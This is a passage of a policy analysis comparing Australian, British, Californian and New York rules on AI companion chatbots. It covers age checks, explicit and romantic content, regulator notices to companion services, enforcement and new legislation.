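Australia's Online Safety Act lets industry associations draft codes for their own part of the online industry. The regulator, eSafety, registers a draft if it gives the community appropriate safeguards, and the code then binds every company in that part of the industry. If a draft doesn't provide those safeguards, eSafety can write a standard itself, as it did for how some services handle child sexual abuse material and other illegal material.

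eSafety's *Social Media Services (Core Features) Online Safety Code* (2025) lists the associations behind Australia's nine Age-Restricted Material Codes. These associations represent phone companies, electronics suppliers, digital platforms and games companies, so small companion developers probably had little part in the drafting.

A standalone companion app falls under eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025). This code covers any service whose users can generate restricted material with AI, so it also applies to an assistant with weak filters. A separate code has equivalent rules for chatbots inside social networks, but they apply only if the chatbot is "designed to simulate personal relationships through human-like conversations". A company is exempt from these duties under both codes if its controls make the risk of restricted material "immaterial".

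That exception is narrow. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) interprets "immaterial" as a very low likelihood that anyone could generate such material. The regulator considers virtual girlfriend apps more likely to be high-risk, and says even general services that ban the material usually carry some risk.

### How a service assesses its own risk

The company estimates how likely Australian children are to generate each of five kinds of material on its service: pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, high-impact violence and instructions for violence. It has to consider whether it permits the material, how many children are likely to use the service and what changes it plans, and then record its reasons in writing. The rating for each kind of material determines the company's duties:

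| Risk | Tier | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Check age before a user can enter the service or generate the material |
| Moderate | 2 | Either check age, or block the material and keep testing the models |
| Low | 3 | Neither |

A service whose main purpose is to generate pornography goes into Tier 1 automatically. Another companion service might be in Tier 1 for pornography but Tier 3 for instructions for violence.

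Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, has described the codes as a choice between preventing explicit content and checking age, though strictly only Tier 2 services have that choice. A high-risk service can gain it by filtering well enough to lower its rating to Tier 2, or avoid the scheme's main duties by making the risk immaterial.

A company that underrates its own risk may avoid checking users' ages until eSafety asks to see its reasoning. eSafety can also demand a compliance report, but a standalone companion service does not have to submit its first one until March 2027, when the code will have been in force for a year.

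Like Meta's internal standards, the codes restrict explicit material but leave out most romance.

### Which age checks count

Services can match a user's face to a photo identity document, estimate age from a face, check a credit card or use a digital identity wallet. They can also infer age with AI or accept a parent's confirmation of the user's age. Asking users to state their age is not enough, nor is a clause in the terms of service excluding children. A service that accepts only government documents would probably fail the requirement to treat users fairly.

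eSafety sets no minimum accuracy and leaves each company to decide what error rate is acceptable. This lets a small service choose a method it can afford, but could also let it use one of the weak facial estimation products that NIST found. A parent's word is also weak evidence when some parents help their children pass age checks.

### Penalties and app stores

The maximum penalty for a company is A$49.5 million per breach, but breaking a code does not lead directly to a fine. eSafety first has to direct the company to comply, and can ask a court for a penalty only if the company disobeys. The law sets the maximum at 30,000 penalty units for an individual and five times that for a company. At A$330 a unit, this gives:

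30,000 × A$330 × 5 = A$49.5 million

A company could therefore break a code for months, comply when eSafety directs it to, and pay no penalty. The standards eSafety writes itself are stricter, because it can seek a penalty for a breach without first giving a direction.

App stores had until 9 September 2026 to assess their risk and introduce the required age checks for apps rated 18+. They must also take steps to ensure that apps are rated appropriately. Ratings matter because age checks on 18+ apps would not have stopped a child from downloading Grok when Apple's store rated it 12+.

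### What the four services disclosed

On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, asking about the period from July to September. A company that failed to answer risked a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day. The questions concerned the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, which are separate from the codes and which companies have no enforceable duty to meet. The codes had not yet taken effect for these services, so weak answers about pornography do not show that a company broke them.

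None of the four services had robust age assurance. Chai took no action when it found users below its minimum age, while the others said they banned or suspended them. The table compares the rest of their safeguards. It uses eSafety's broader definition of CSAM, which includes text and material that sexualises children without showing abuse. "New" CSAM is material that nobody has yet confirmed and added to a database. The shares exclude models that eSafety considered irrelevant to a particular check, such as those that only moderate content.

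| Safeguard | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked users' messages for new CSAM | All models | Two thirds of models, including one checked by a partner | 56% of models, using only a list of banned words | 67% of models |
| Checked the chatbot's output for new CSAM | All models | Two thirds of models | No models | 50% of models |
| Reported CSAM to authorities | Known material in users' messages, but not new material | Did not say that it did | Images found in users' messages | Did not say that it did |
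| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tested models for safety failures | All models | All models | Some models | Some models |

These percentages are shares of models, and one model may handle far more conversations than another. Nomi's percentages are consistent with a total of six models, in which case adding a check to one more model would raise its share by 17 percentage points. Nomi's own main model had no check for pornography on either users' messages or its replies. eSafety gives two incompatible figures for the share of Nomi's models without output checks for pornography, 33% in its text and 67% in the description of its chart.

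Chub AI did not check any output for pornography or CSAM. It said it chose models that it believed were less likely to generate adult content, but had no way to verify this. Without a proper age check, a filter was the main safeguard left for children, although a service for adults has little reason to filter out lawful pornography. Chub AI said it had blocked explicit companions in Australia from July 2025, but when Australians searched for some of them, it showed a message suggesting a way around the restriction.

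US law requires American companies to report any CSAM they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Australia's standards also require reporting. Australia's broader definition of CSAM may explain some of the gaps in reporting, but it would not excuse a service from reporting images. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for CSAM, a penalty eSafety considered inappropriate for illegal material.

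Character.AI's 37 safety staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. It had about 20 million monthly users worldwide, or roughly one safety worker for every 540,000. Chai reported 6.5 safety staff, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Nomi had seven employees in total and said they shared the safety work. A company that small can still buy filters and moderation from outside, but someone has to check that they work and deal with reports of harm.

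During the three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports of pornography and 1,527 of CSAM. Chai confirmed 504 reports of pornography and eight of CSAM. Nomi had no reports of pornography and two of CSAM. Chub AI confirmed 47 CSAM reports, all of which were about drawings and came from trusted organisations or individuals. These counts are a poor guide to which service was safest, because Character.AI was much larger and Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography, so a report about it could not count as a breach.

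### Training, testing and signs of distress

Character.AI, Chai and Nomi used customers' conversations to fine-tune their models. If a service does not know which users are children, children's sexual role-play can end up in the training data and make similar replies more likely. Character.AI and Chai said they screened this data for pornography, CSAM and self-harm. Nomi described a classifier for CSAM and self-harm but did not mention pornography. Chub AI did not train on its users' conversations, but it screened little of the data it used for fine-tuning.

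The companies responded differently when testers found faults. Chai and Character.AI said they retrained their classifiers. Nomi adjusted its instructions to filter CSAM better and held back models that failed tests on self-harm. Chub AI made no changes in response to testing during the period.

eSafety also asked whether the services used sentiment analysis, software that judges whether text is positive or negative, to notice when a conversation was taking a harmful turn. None did. Chai called it "technically inappropriate" for fiction, which is a reasonable objection, since a user writing a sad scene may be perfectly happy. It instead used a classifier that tried to identify what the user wanted from the conversation. Nomi said that a well-trained language model could recognise distress by itself. eSafety published no test results for either approach.

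### How far to trust the answers

The companies supplied these answers, and eSafety did not test them. The regulator recorded whether a company had a tool but not how well the tool worked, so a crude list of banned words and a good classifier both count as a check.

The admissions are more believable than the reassurances, because Chub AI had no obvious reason to say it lacked output filters if it had them. Character.AI may also have checked every relevant model, as it claimed, but that does not mean children were safe. In the campaign groups' tests published in September 2025, accounts registered to children had hundreds of harmful interactions on Character.AI's teenage version.

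Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that in November 2026 Inman Grant said online platforms' policies and assurances are not enough to show whether their safeguards work. She wants regulators to have the skills and powers to examine the systems themselves. For companion services, eSafety could start by running the same set of conversations on all four and publishing the failure rates.

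### What the companies changed

All four companies changed their services or promised to:

- Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, after eSafety had contacted it but before the formal notice.
- Character.AI introduced age assurance in Australia in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s there.
- Chai ended free access in Australia on 8 March 2026, the day before the codes took effect. Users can still download the app, but need a paid subscription to chat.
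- Nomi promised "further age assurance functionality". It is unclear whether it has introduced the new checks.

Character.AI's change was the most directly aimed at children. Chai's subscription is not an age check, though it may keep out many teenagers who cannot or will not pay.

The timing suggests that regulation influenced at least some of these decisions. The notices probably mattered less for Character.AI, which was also facing lawsuits and announced less than two weeks after receiving its notice that it would end open-ended chat for minors worldwide.

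### Enforcement since March 2026

eSafety named AI chatbots that can generate sexual material among its first priorities under the codes, but its first formal action was against a nudification service. eSafety (2026) ordered the company, based in Argentina, to introduce protections for children within 14 days. The site was attracting nearly 40,000 visits a month from Australia, and the company had not replied to earlier contact. If it disobeyed, eSafety could seek a penalty or order search engines to remove links to the site.

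By 20 November, eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* listed three actions under these codes. The entry for 19 May matches the nudification case. On 16 June eSafety acted against another service for failing to check ages before letting users generate restricted material or view pornography. On 6 November it acted against a service in the messaging, gaming and dating category for failing to assess its risks or give eSafety its reasoning. eSafety withheld all three names on public safety grounds, so outsiders cannot tell whether either of the later cases involved a companion chatbot.

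Withholding a service's name avoids advertising a harmful site, but it stops parents and researchers from checking whether the service has changed. The outcomes of these cases are unclear.

An earlier case suggests that eSafety can influence foreign companies. Three nudification services withdrew from Australia after eSafety acted in late 2025 under the rules on illegal material. They later returned under a new owner with mandatory age checks.

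### The new duty of care

On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to prevent foreseeable harm. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that services must assess their risks in writing every year and do more to protect under-18s from pornography. According to The News International's *Australia tightens rules on internet platforms with new harmful content law* (2026), the Act replaces the existing codes, but it is unclear when companies will stop having to follow them.

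The Act may also close part of the gap on romance. In the lower house, the independent MP Kate Chaney proposed an amendment on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage users to depend on them in place of human relationships. The government supported it and the house passed it, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment does not ban children from using chatbots, but services would have to protect them from this behaviour. A service could therefore break the law even if its companion never becomes explicit. It will be difficult to decide when warmth becomes simulated intimacy, which is harder to define than pornography.

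Some powers have already taken effect. eSafety can now order the removal or blocking of nudification apps and websites, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

### Objections to the codes

One objection to industry-written rules is that companies will write rules they find easy to follow. The codes give this concern some support, because each company rates its own risk and chooses its own error rate for age checks. Inman Grant calls the arrangement a best-practice example of cooperation between industry and regulator. She can refuse to register a weak draft, and she enforces the codes once they are in force. eSafety could have insisted on a maximum error rate and still drawn on industry experts, who may know better than officials what is technically possible.

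The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, objected to the campaign against chatbots itself. Its *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025) argues that Australia had little evidence of harm beyond anecdotes and a few publicised cases. The education minister said chatbots were bullying children when he launched a review of bullying, but the review did not mention chatbots.

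That was a fair criticism in October 2025. In eSafety's later survey, 4% of 13- to 17-year-olds who had used a chatbot said one had chatted with them about kissing or sex. This is some evidence of exposure, but it does not show how many were harmed. Still, a country can reasonably keep explicit material from children without first measuring the harm, as most countries do with pornography.

Other critics worry that regulation will restrict lawful speech. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reports that some called the plan to restrict emotionally intimate chatbots part of an "Orwellian" system of censorship. iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* reports that eSafety rejected a warning that the duty-of-care bill would chill free speech, arguing that internet companies depend on engagement to make money.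 That explains why companies might resist regulation, but it does not address the concerns of users who fear losing access to lawful material.

eSafety has a better answer on the codes. In eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes*, a fact sheet, the regulator says that adults can still see lawful material, that no service has to demand government identification, and that services need not share information about users with the government. This meets the charge of outright censorship, but adults still bear some of the cost. They may have to prove their age to continue a private conversation, and a Tier 2 service can avoid age checks by blocking explicit material for everyone. Chub AI's Australian customers lost the whole service, including whatever lawful role-play they had used it for, because the company chose to leave.

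## The United Kingdom: an investigation, a gap for text and a ban for under-18s

Britain's main age-check duties for pornography took effect in July 2025, more than seven months before Australia's codes applied to companion apps. The British duties are narrower, because they cover pictures, video and sound but not writing. The government has promised to keep under-18s away from sexual chatbots, but by early December 2026 it had not made the necessary regulations.

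### The investigation of Joi.com

On 15 January 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which runs Joi.com, a site where people chat with AI characters. (Joi.com is a different service from Nomi, which eSafety questioned in Australia.) In late 2025 Novi's service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, including 100,000 to 300,000 in Britain.

Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) concerns two duties in the Online Safety Act. Under section 12, services that allow pornography must use highly effective age assurance to keep children from it. Under section 36, a company must assess whether children are likely to use its service and keep a written record. It can conclude that children cannot access the service only if it already has effective age checks, so it cannot rely on terms of service that require users to be adults.

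The case was still open in June 2026, and Ofcom does not appear to have announced a decision since. If Ofcom thinks Novi broke the rules, it has to send the company a provisional decision and consider its reply before making a final one. It could then fine Novi up to the same maximum as in its case against X. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

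Almost eleven months is a long time for a case about whether a website checks ages, though another section 12 case, Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of fapello.com's compliance* (2025), took nine. Opening an investigation does not in itself require a company to change anything, so a child who could reach pornography on Joi.com in January may have been able to do so for months afterwards.

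### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, mainly with social networks, search engines and pornography sites in mind. According to Ofcom, a chatbot comes under the Act if it is, or is part of, at least one of these:

- a service where users can share content with each other;
- a service that searches more than one website or database;
- a service that publishes pornographic images, video or audio.

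A service can easily count as a sharing service. Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* gives the example of a group chat between several people and a chatbot. In an open letter in late 2024, Ofcom also included sites where users build chatbots and publish them for other people, and treated those chatbots' replies as content made by users.

Services that offer sharing or search must assess the risk of harmful content, take steps to reduce that risk and give users an easy way to report the content. A company that only publishes its own pornography has a simpler duty, which is to keep children from seeing it.

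The Act may cover a service without covering everything its chatbot writes. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether replies from a chatbot that the company itself controls count as regulated content. If they don't, the safety duties might apply to a screenshot that a teenager posts in a group but not to the private conversation it came from.

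### The exemption for text

Section 81 of the Act requires companies that publish their own pornography to check ages. The definition of pornography in section 79 excludes text alone, and text accompanied only by emojis or a non-pornographic animated picture. Section 61 makes a similar exception for content that users share, so the duty to check ages under section 12 doesn't apply to written pornography shared by users.

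Exempting text is reasonable for a website of erotic stories, whose readers would otherwise have to prove their age to read what a bookshop sells without asking for identification. But text is a companion app's main product. Section 79 expressly includes pornography that software generates for a single user, so an explicit picture counts even if nobody else sees it, but explicit text in the same chat does not.

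Ofcom's guide describes the age-check duty as covering images, video and audio, which matches the Act. The guide can give a different impression where it describes unregulated chatbots as ones that "cannot generate pornographic content", because read literally, that would put an erotic text companion under the Act.

Three imaginary services show how this works in practice.

Ada is a virtual girlfriend chatbot that writes explicit messages. The company that runs it wrote its character, it doesn't search the web, and users can't share anything with each other. The Online Safety Act does not apply to it. The company has no duty under the Act to ask customers their age, and would not break the Act if a 13-year-old used the service.

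Bella is the same as Ada, except that she also sends explicit pictures. Section 81 therefore requires highly effective age checks, but only to keep children from the pictures. The company could put the check in front of the picture feature and leave the explicit text open to everyone. If Bella spoke her explicit messages aloud, Section 81 would cover them as audio, even though it doesn't cover the same words on the screen.

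Playhouse is a library of characters that users write and publish for each other, with conversations in text. It is a sharing service, so the company has to assess the risks to children and deal with illegal content. But written pornography does not trigger an age check. It might fall under the broader category of content that carries a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. The company would then have to reduce the risk, but could choose how.

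If Playhouse let users share explicit pictures of their characters, section 12 would require age checks. The only exception is for a company whose terms of service ban pornography for all users. Such a company must still protect children from any pornography that gets through, but the Act does not specify age checks as the way to do it. This exception is weak, because children had sexual conversations on Character.AI despite its ban on pornography.

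Ofcom's choice of section 12 for the Novi case suggests that it sees Joi.com as closer to Playhouse than to Bella and thinks the site has more than explicit text. Novi could dispute either point. Ofcom used section 81 against Itai Tech, the company behind a nudification site, and fined it £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check ages. Itai Tech responded to the investigation by blocking visitors with British internet addresses, according to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply*.

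A companion chatbot company could therefore avoid British age checks by dropping pictures and keeping erotic text chat. That would remove some of the risk to children, but a long sexual relationship with a chatbot takes place mostly in writing.

### What is law and what is only promised

On 15 June 2026 the government announced that it would bar under-18s from chatbots that "primarily offer sexualised content". It would also stop other chatbots from offering children features that enable sexually explicit content or sexual role-play. In July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a policy paper that repeats both promises and adds a few more. The table shows where the main measures stood on 8 December 2026.

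| Measure | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks for pornographic images, video and audio | Online Safety Act 2023 | In force |
| Duties on more chatbots to deal with illegal content | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Power in force, consultation open, no regulations |
| Ban on under-18s using mainly sexual chatbots | Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 | Power in force, ban promised, no regulations |
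| No sexual role-play for children on other chatbots | Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 | Power in force, rule promised, no regulations |
| Compulsory breaks for under-18s | Probably the same Act | Promised, no regulations |
| Crime of supplying an unsafe chatbot | None | Dropped in April 2026 |

Both 2026 Acts became law on 29 April, and each adds a new power to the Online Safety Act. The power in the Crime and Policing Act concerns illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or assist serious crimes, so it is poorly suited to companions that send children explicit messages. An adult who sends a 15-year-old sexual messages for gratification commits a crime in Britain, but the offence applies only to a person acting for that purpose, which excludes a chatbot. The power does let ministers change the parts of the Online Safety Act that mention bots, so they could try to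 address this problem.

The power in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act is a better fit. Under a part of the Act headed *Online safety etc*, ministers can require a service to keep out children below a chosen age, or to keep them from particular features. Ministers must be acting to protect children from a risk of harm, but the content does not have to be illegal, and the power is not limited to pictures. They could use it to keep children away from Ada. They could also accidentally undo this by basing the new rules on the 2023 Act's definition of pornography, which would bring back the exemption for text.

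The Act requires ministers to make rules after the national consultation that began in March 2026 and drew more than 116,000 responses, but lets them decide which rules are appropriate. It does not commit them to a ban on sexual chatbots, and the only basis for that ban so far is the June announcement.

The ban for under-18s will probably take some time. The government put social media first and aimed to send Parliament its regulations for under-16s by the end of 2026. It promised further regulations within a year of the July paper, so the chatbot rules might not reach Parliament until the summer of 2027. Those rules also have to define which chatbots they cover. The government has said only that it will exempt those typically used in business or customer service.

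Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in the July paper that Britain was becoming the first country to ban sexualised chatbots for under-18s, but China has a better claim to be first. China already prohibited obscene content for everyone, and its ban on offering minors virtual partners took effect on 15 July 2026.

China's rules also cover romance, which the British proposals mostly leave alone. In the British consultation, 80% of those who answered the full questionnaire thought chatbots that mimic friendship posed particular risks, as did 68% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version. People chose whether to respond, so these figures do not represent the public, but respondents' concerns did go beyond sex. The government responded with the compulsory breaks, and a panel of experts is to advise on their length and frequency. A 14-year-old could still have a chatbot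 girlfriend that professed love every evening, as long as it avoided sexual content and the chats included the required breaks.

### The consultation on illegal content

The government began to use its other power on 8 December, when it opened a consultation on illegal content. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), explains that two chatbots can pose a similar risk but have different protections. The Act covers a chatbot that searches the web but not one that answers only from its own model and has no sharing features. This gap kept the separate Grok app out of Ofcom's investigation of X.

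Ministers had known about the gap for some time. In March, Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI.

The consultation asks which services the new duties should cover and what those services should have to do. The services it considers include image, video and audio generators, and AI tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to send regulations to Parliament later that year. Companies would have to assess how likely their service is to generate such material and make it less likely. Ofcom could fine companies that failed to do so, up to the Act's usual maximum.

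These duties would help most with sexual images of children and intimate images of real people, which are illegal whoever asks for them. They would do less about written role-play involving a child character, because British law is much weaker on such text than on images. They also would not stop a companion from writing lawful erotica to a child.

### Whether the Crime and Policing Act contains a chatbot offence

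Two law firms have given conflicting and incorrect accounts of what Parliament passed. Clyde & Co, as noted earlier, describe a new crime of offering chatbots that generate prohibited content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), a briefing from June, treats the offence as a proposal still going through Parliament, although the bill had become law six weeks earlier.

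The House of Lords did vote for such an offence on 18 March 2026, after Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed it. RPC explains that for adult users it would have covered chatbots that produced content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security. For users under 18, it would also have covered pornography and other material that the Online Safety Act treats as harmful to children. Companies would have had to assess the risks before releasing a chatbot in Britain, and offenders could have faced up to five years in prison.

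The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and the House of Commons did not accept the Lords' amendments. On 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on them. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that she lost by 121 votes to 115.

*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 17* (2026) contains the government's alternative. Section 248 creates the power to regulate illegal AI content. Section 249 requires ministers to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already produced draft regulations. The consultation runs into January, so they will presumably have to write the report. The Act's new AI offences concern tools for making child abuse images and tools for making intimate images. The official text marks the offences on child abuse image tools as not yet in force. Clyde & Co may have been describing an earlier version of the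 bill, since the House of Commons Library listed chatbot offences among the changes the Lords had made.

Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a copy of the official record, records Kidron's complaint that she had met with "process, not action" while chatbots were already grooming children. She said the planned regulations offered neither enforcement nor redress, and left parents with nowhere to go. Lord Hanson, the minister, replied that the government shared her objective but differed over the most effective and enforceable way to reach it.

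Kidron was right that the power would protect nobody until ministers used it, and more than seven months later they had only started to consult. Her point about enforcement is weaker, because section 248 allows regulations to give Ofcom powers to investigate and fine AI companies, and to make those companies run complaints procedures. The section does not mention compensation for families.

A criminal offence would have put more pressure on executives than a fine on their company. But a prosecutor would have had to prove the case to a criminal standard, often against a company with no staff in Britain. Ofcom can act on weaker proof and order a company to fix a fault, which is probably more useful when a filter works badly than when a company doesn't care. The offence might also have left out erotic text, if it took both its definition of pornography and its list of harmful material from the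 Online Safety Act.

### What "primarily" might leave out

Many companion services are not built mainly around sex. On an app like Character.AI, users write the characters, which can include history tutors, cartoon heroes and jealous boyfriends. Such an app could carry a great deal of sexual role-play without "primarily" offering it, and under-18s would then keep their access.

The other half of the June announcement partly addresses this objection. A general app could keep its young users but could not offer them features that enable sexual role-play, no matter who wrote the character.

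A mainly sexual service would have to keep children out, whereas a general app could let them in and try to keep the sexual content from them. The rule for general apps would be easier to satisfy but harder to enforce. Character.AI tried this approach with its teenage version and failed to block such content reliably. Whether a service is "primarily" sexual therefore decides whether children's safety there depends on an age check alone or on filters as well.

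It is also unclear what "features that enable" sexual role-play would mean. If a feature is something like a switch for explicit content, a company could comply by hiding the switch from children while still letting them create characters, which can be used for almost any kind of role-play. If a feature is anything the model might write, every chatbot that children use would break the rule the first time a filter failed. A workable rule would have to fall somewhere in between, perhaps by requiring companies to test their service on children's accounts and keep failures below a stated rate.

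The government also hasn't explained how anyone would measure "primarily". Suppose a tenth of an app's characters are sexual but they attract 60% of the conversations. The app is mainly sexual if measured by conversations, but not if measured by characters. A company could also easily lower the share of sexual characters by adding thousands of non-sexual cartoon characters. In the Alien Chat case, 29% of the sampled chat was obscene, and an app with the same share might not count as primarily sexual in Britain.

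Australia's codes mostly avoid this problem because they put even a general app in the top tier if children are likely enough to generate pornography on it. Britain could still do something similar, because the Act lets ministers choose which services and features to restrict. The word "primarily" comes from the government's announcement, not the Act.

The simplest version would require an age check on any service that allows sexual role-play, in text or pictures. It would cover Ada, Bella and Playhouse, and ChatGPT if OpenAI revived its plan for erotica. Many more adults would have to prove their age, and some general apps would probably remove sexual content for everyone instead of checking ages.

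## California, New York and the other American state laws

Twelve American states had laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Britain has so far only promised such laws. The most demanding are California's second law, most of which applies from July 2027, and a New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both restrict romantic as well as explicit content and penalise a company for not knowing how old its users are.

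### California's first law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of how a company markets it. The definition covers chatbots that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, some voice-controlled speakers, and video game characters that can talk only about the game.

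Most of SB 243 deals with suicide and with telling users that they are talking to software. Its rule on sexual content protects only users the operator knows are minors. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" for those users, or from "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". Most written role-play falls outside the rule, because a chatbot can write an explicit scene with a 14-year-old without producing an image or directly telling the child to engage in sexual conduct.

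Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The minimum helps families because psychological harm is hard to value in money. But a family suing over sexual content would have to show that the company knew the child's age.

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, tried to extend it to text with SB 300. The new bill would also have removed the words "reasonable measures", so that companies had to prevent the content outright. Business groups objected that a single bad reply could then make a careful company liable. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) that if the risk of liability was really so great, it raised significant questions about whether the products were safe for minors. The Assembly moved the bill to its inactive file on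 30 August 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). The legislature passed a much broader bill the next day.

### Adam's Law

The broader bill grew out of AB 1064, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit interactions with them. Newsom said the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors, and promised to work on a replacement. The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. They put it on hold after child safety groups and others criticised its contents and how it came about, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

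Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family blames ChatGPT. GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation, provides the full text on its page *SB 1119* (2026).

From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use its chatbot must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour. One is "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". The chatbot must also not claim to have emotions, claim to understand the child because of a special relationship, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. Meta's internal standards forbade explicit role-play but would still have broken this law.

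The rule on sexual content bars "engaging in obscene matter or sexual abuse material with a child user". California's definition of obscene matter includes writing, which narrows the gap for text, but much explicit writing is not legally obscene. If a 16-year-old asked for an erotic story about two invented adults, the chatbot might be able to write one without breaking the obscenity rule or the romance rule. If it played the child's lover, it would break the romance rule even if the language was mild.

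The law also sets limits that only a parent can change. A child's chatbot can't draw on past conversations or send notifications, and the child can use it for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Users aged 16 and 17 can return to stored conversations, as long as the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The limit on memory may do as much to prevent romantic relationships as the ban on romantic replies, because it is hard to sustain one with a chatbot that can't remember past conversations.

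Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children can sue too, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. Unlike the older law, Adam's Law sets no $1,000 minimum for damages, so a family may find it harder to recover money under it.

Large operators must also pay for an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably excuses nearly every specialist companion service.

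Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own rules on sexual and romantic content don't start until 1 July. For those six months, it seems that neither law will stop a companion chatbot from showing explicit pictures to a user known to be 12, though more general laws on sexual material and minors may still apply.

### Why the trigger matters

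Under SB 243, a company benefits from not knowing its users' ages. Its duty to keep sexual pictures from minors covers only users it knows are minors, so a company that never asks users their ages avoids that duty. Each child a company identifies with age-detection software brings new duties and a possible lawsuit.

Adam's Law removes this advantage by requiring operators either to establish each user's age or to give every user the protections meant for children. A virtual girlfriend service could not survive if it had to stop flirting with everyone, so it will check ages. A company that makes a homework helper might prefer to protect everyone, since few of its users would miss romantic content. But it would also have to switch off memory and apply the two-hour limit for adults, unless it actually knew they were adults.

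For apps, age checks will rely mostly on the user's device. Another California law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account and then pass an age range to the app. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a developer who receives this signal is treated as knowing the user's age range. The signal often won't be available for people using a web browser, so the company must "reasonably" determine that they are not minors. California's attorney general is still writing the rules for this. The draft accepts facial age estimates, government identification and cryptographic proofs, but not self-declaration.

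As with any device-based check, a child using a parent's tablet may pass as an adult, and under Adam's Law the company will have a legal reason to accept that signal. The law gives companies a strong incentive to obtain an age signal but much less incentive to check that it is accurate.

A company can also exclude children, which exempts it from most of the law as long as it checks ages and publishes a description of how it does so. For a small company, this will often be the cheapest option. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it would shut minors out, but the law he signed may lead many companies to do that themselves. Shutting children out would be a good result with apps built around sex, but a worse one with general assistants that they use to study.

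### New York's law

New York passed its first AI companion law in 2025. It requires companies to tell users they are talking to software and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second, far stricter law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026.

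The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface "that provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition does not mention relationships or social needs, so almost every chatbot counts as a "covered AI companion". The law exempts tools that businesses use internally. It also exempts customer service bots and research or technical assistants, but only if they cannot respond on other subjects.

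The law lists 12 "unsafe" features. Those most relevant to companions are outputs or uses of data that:

- suggest the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel emotions;
- state or imply that it has a personal relationship with the user;
- present its personal opinions or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- raise the user's emotions without being asked;
- draw on personal matters the user mentioned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before.

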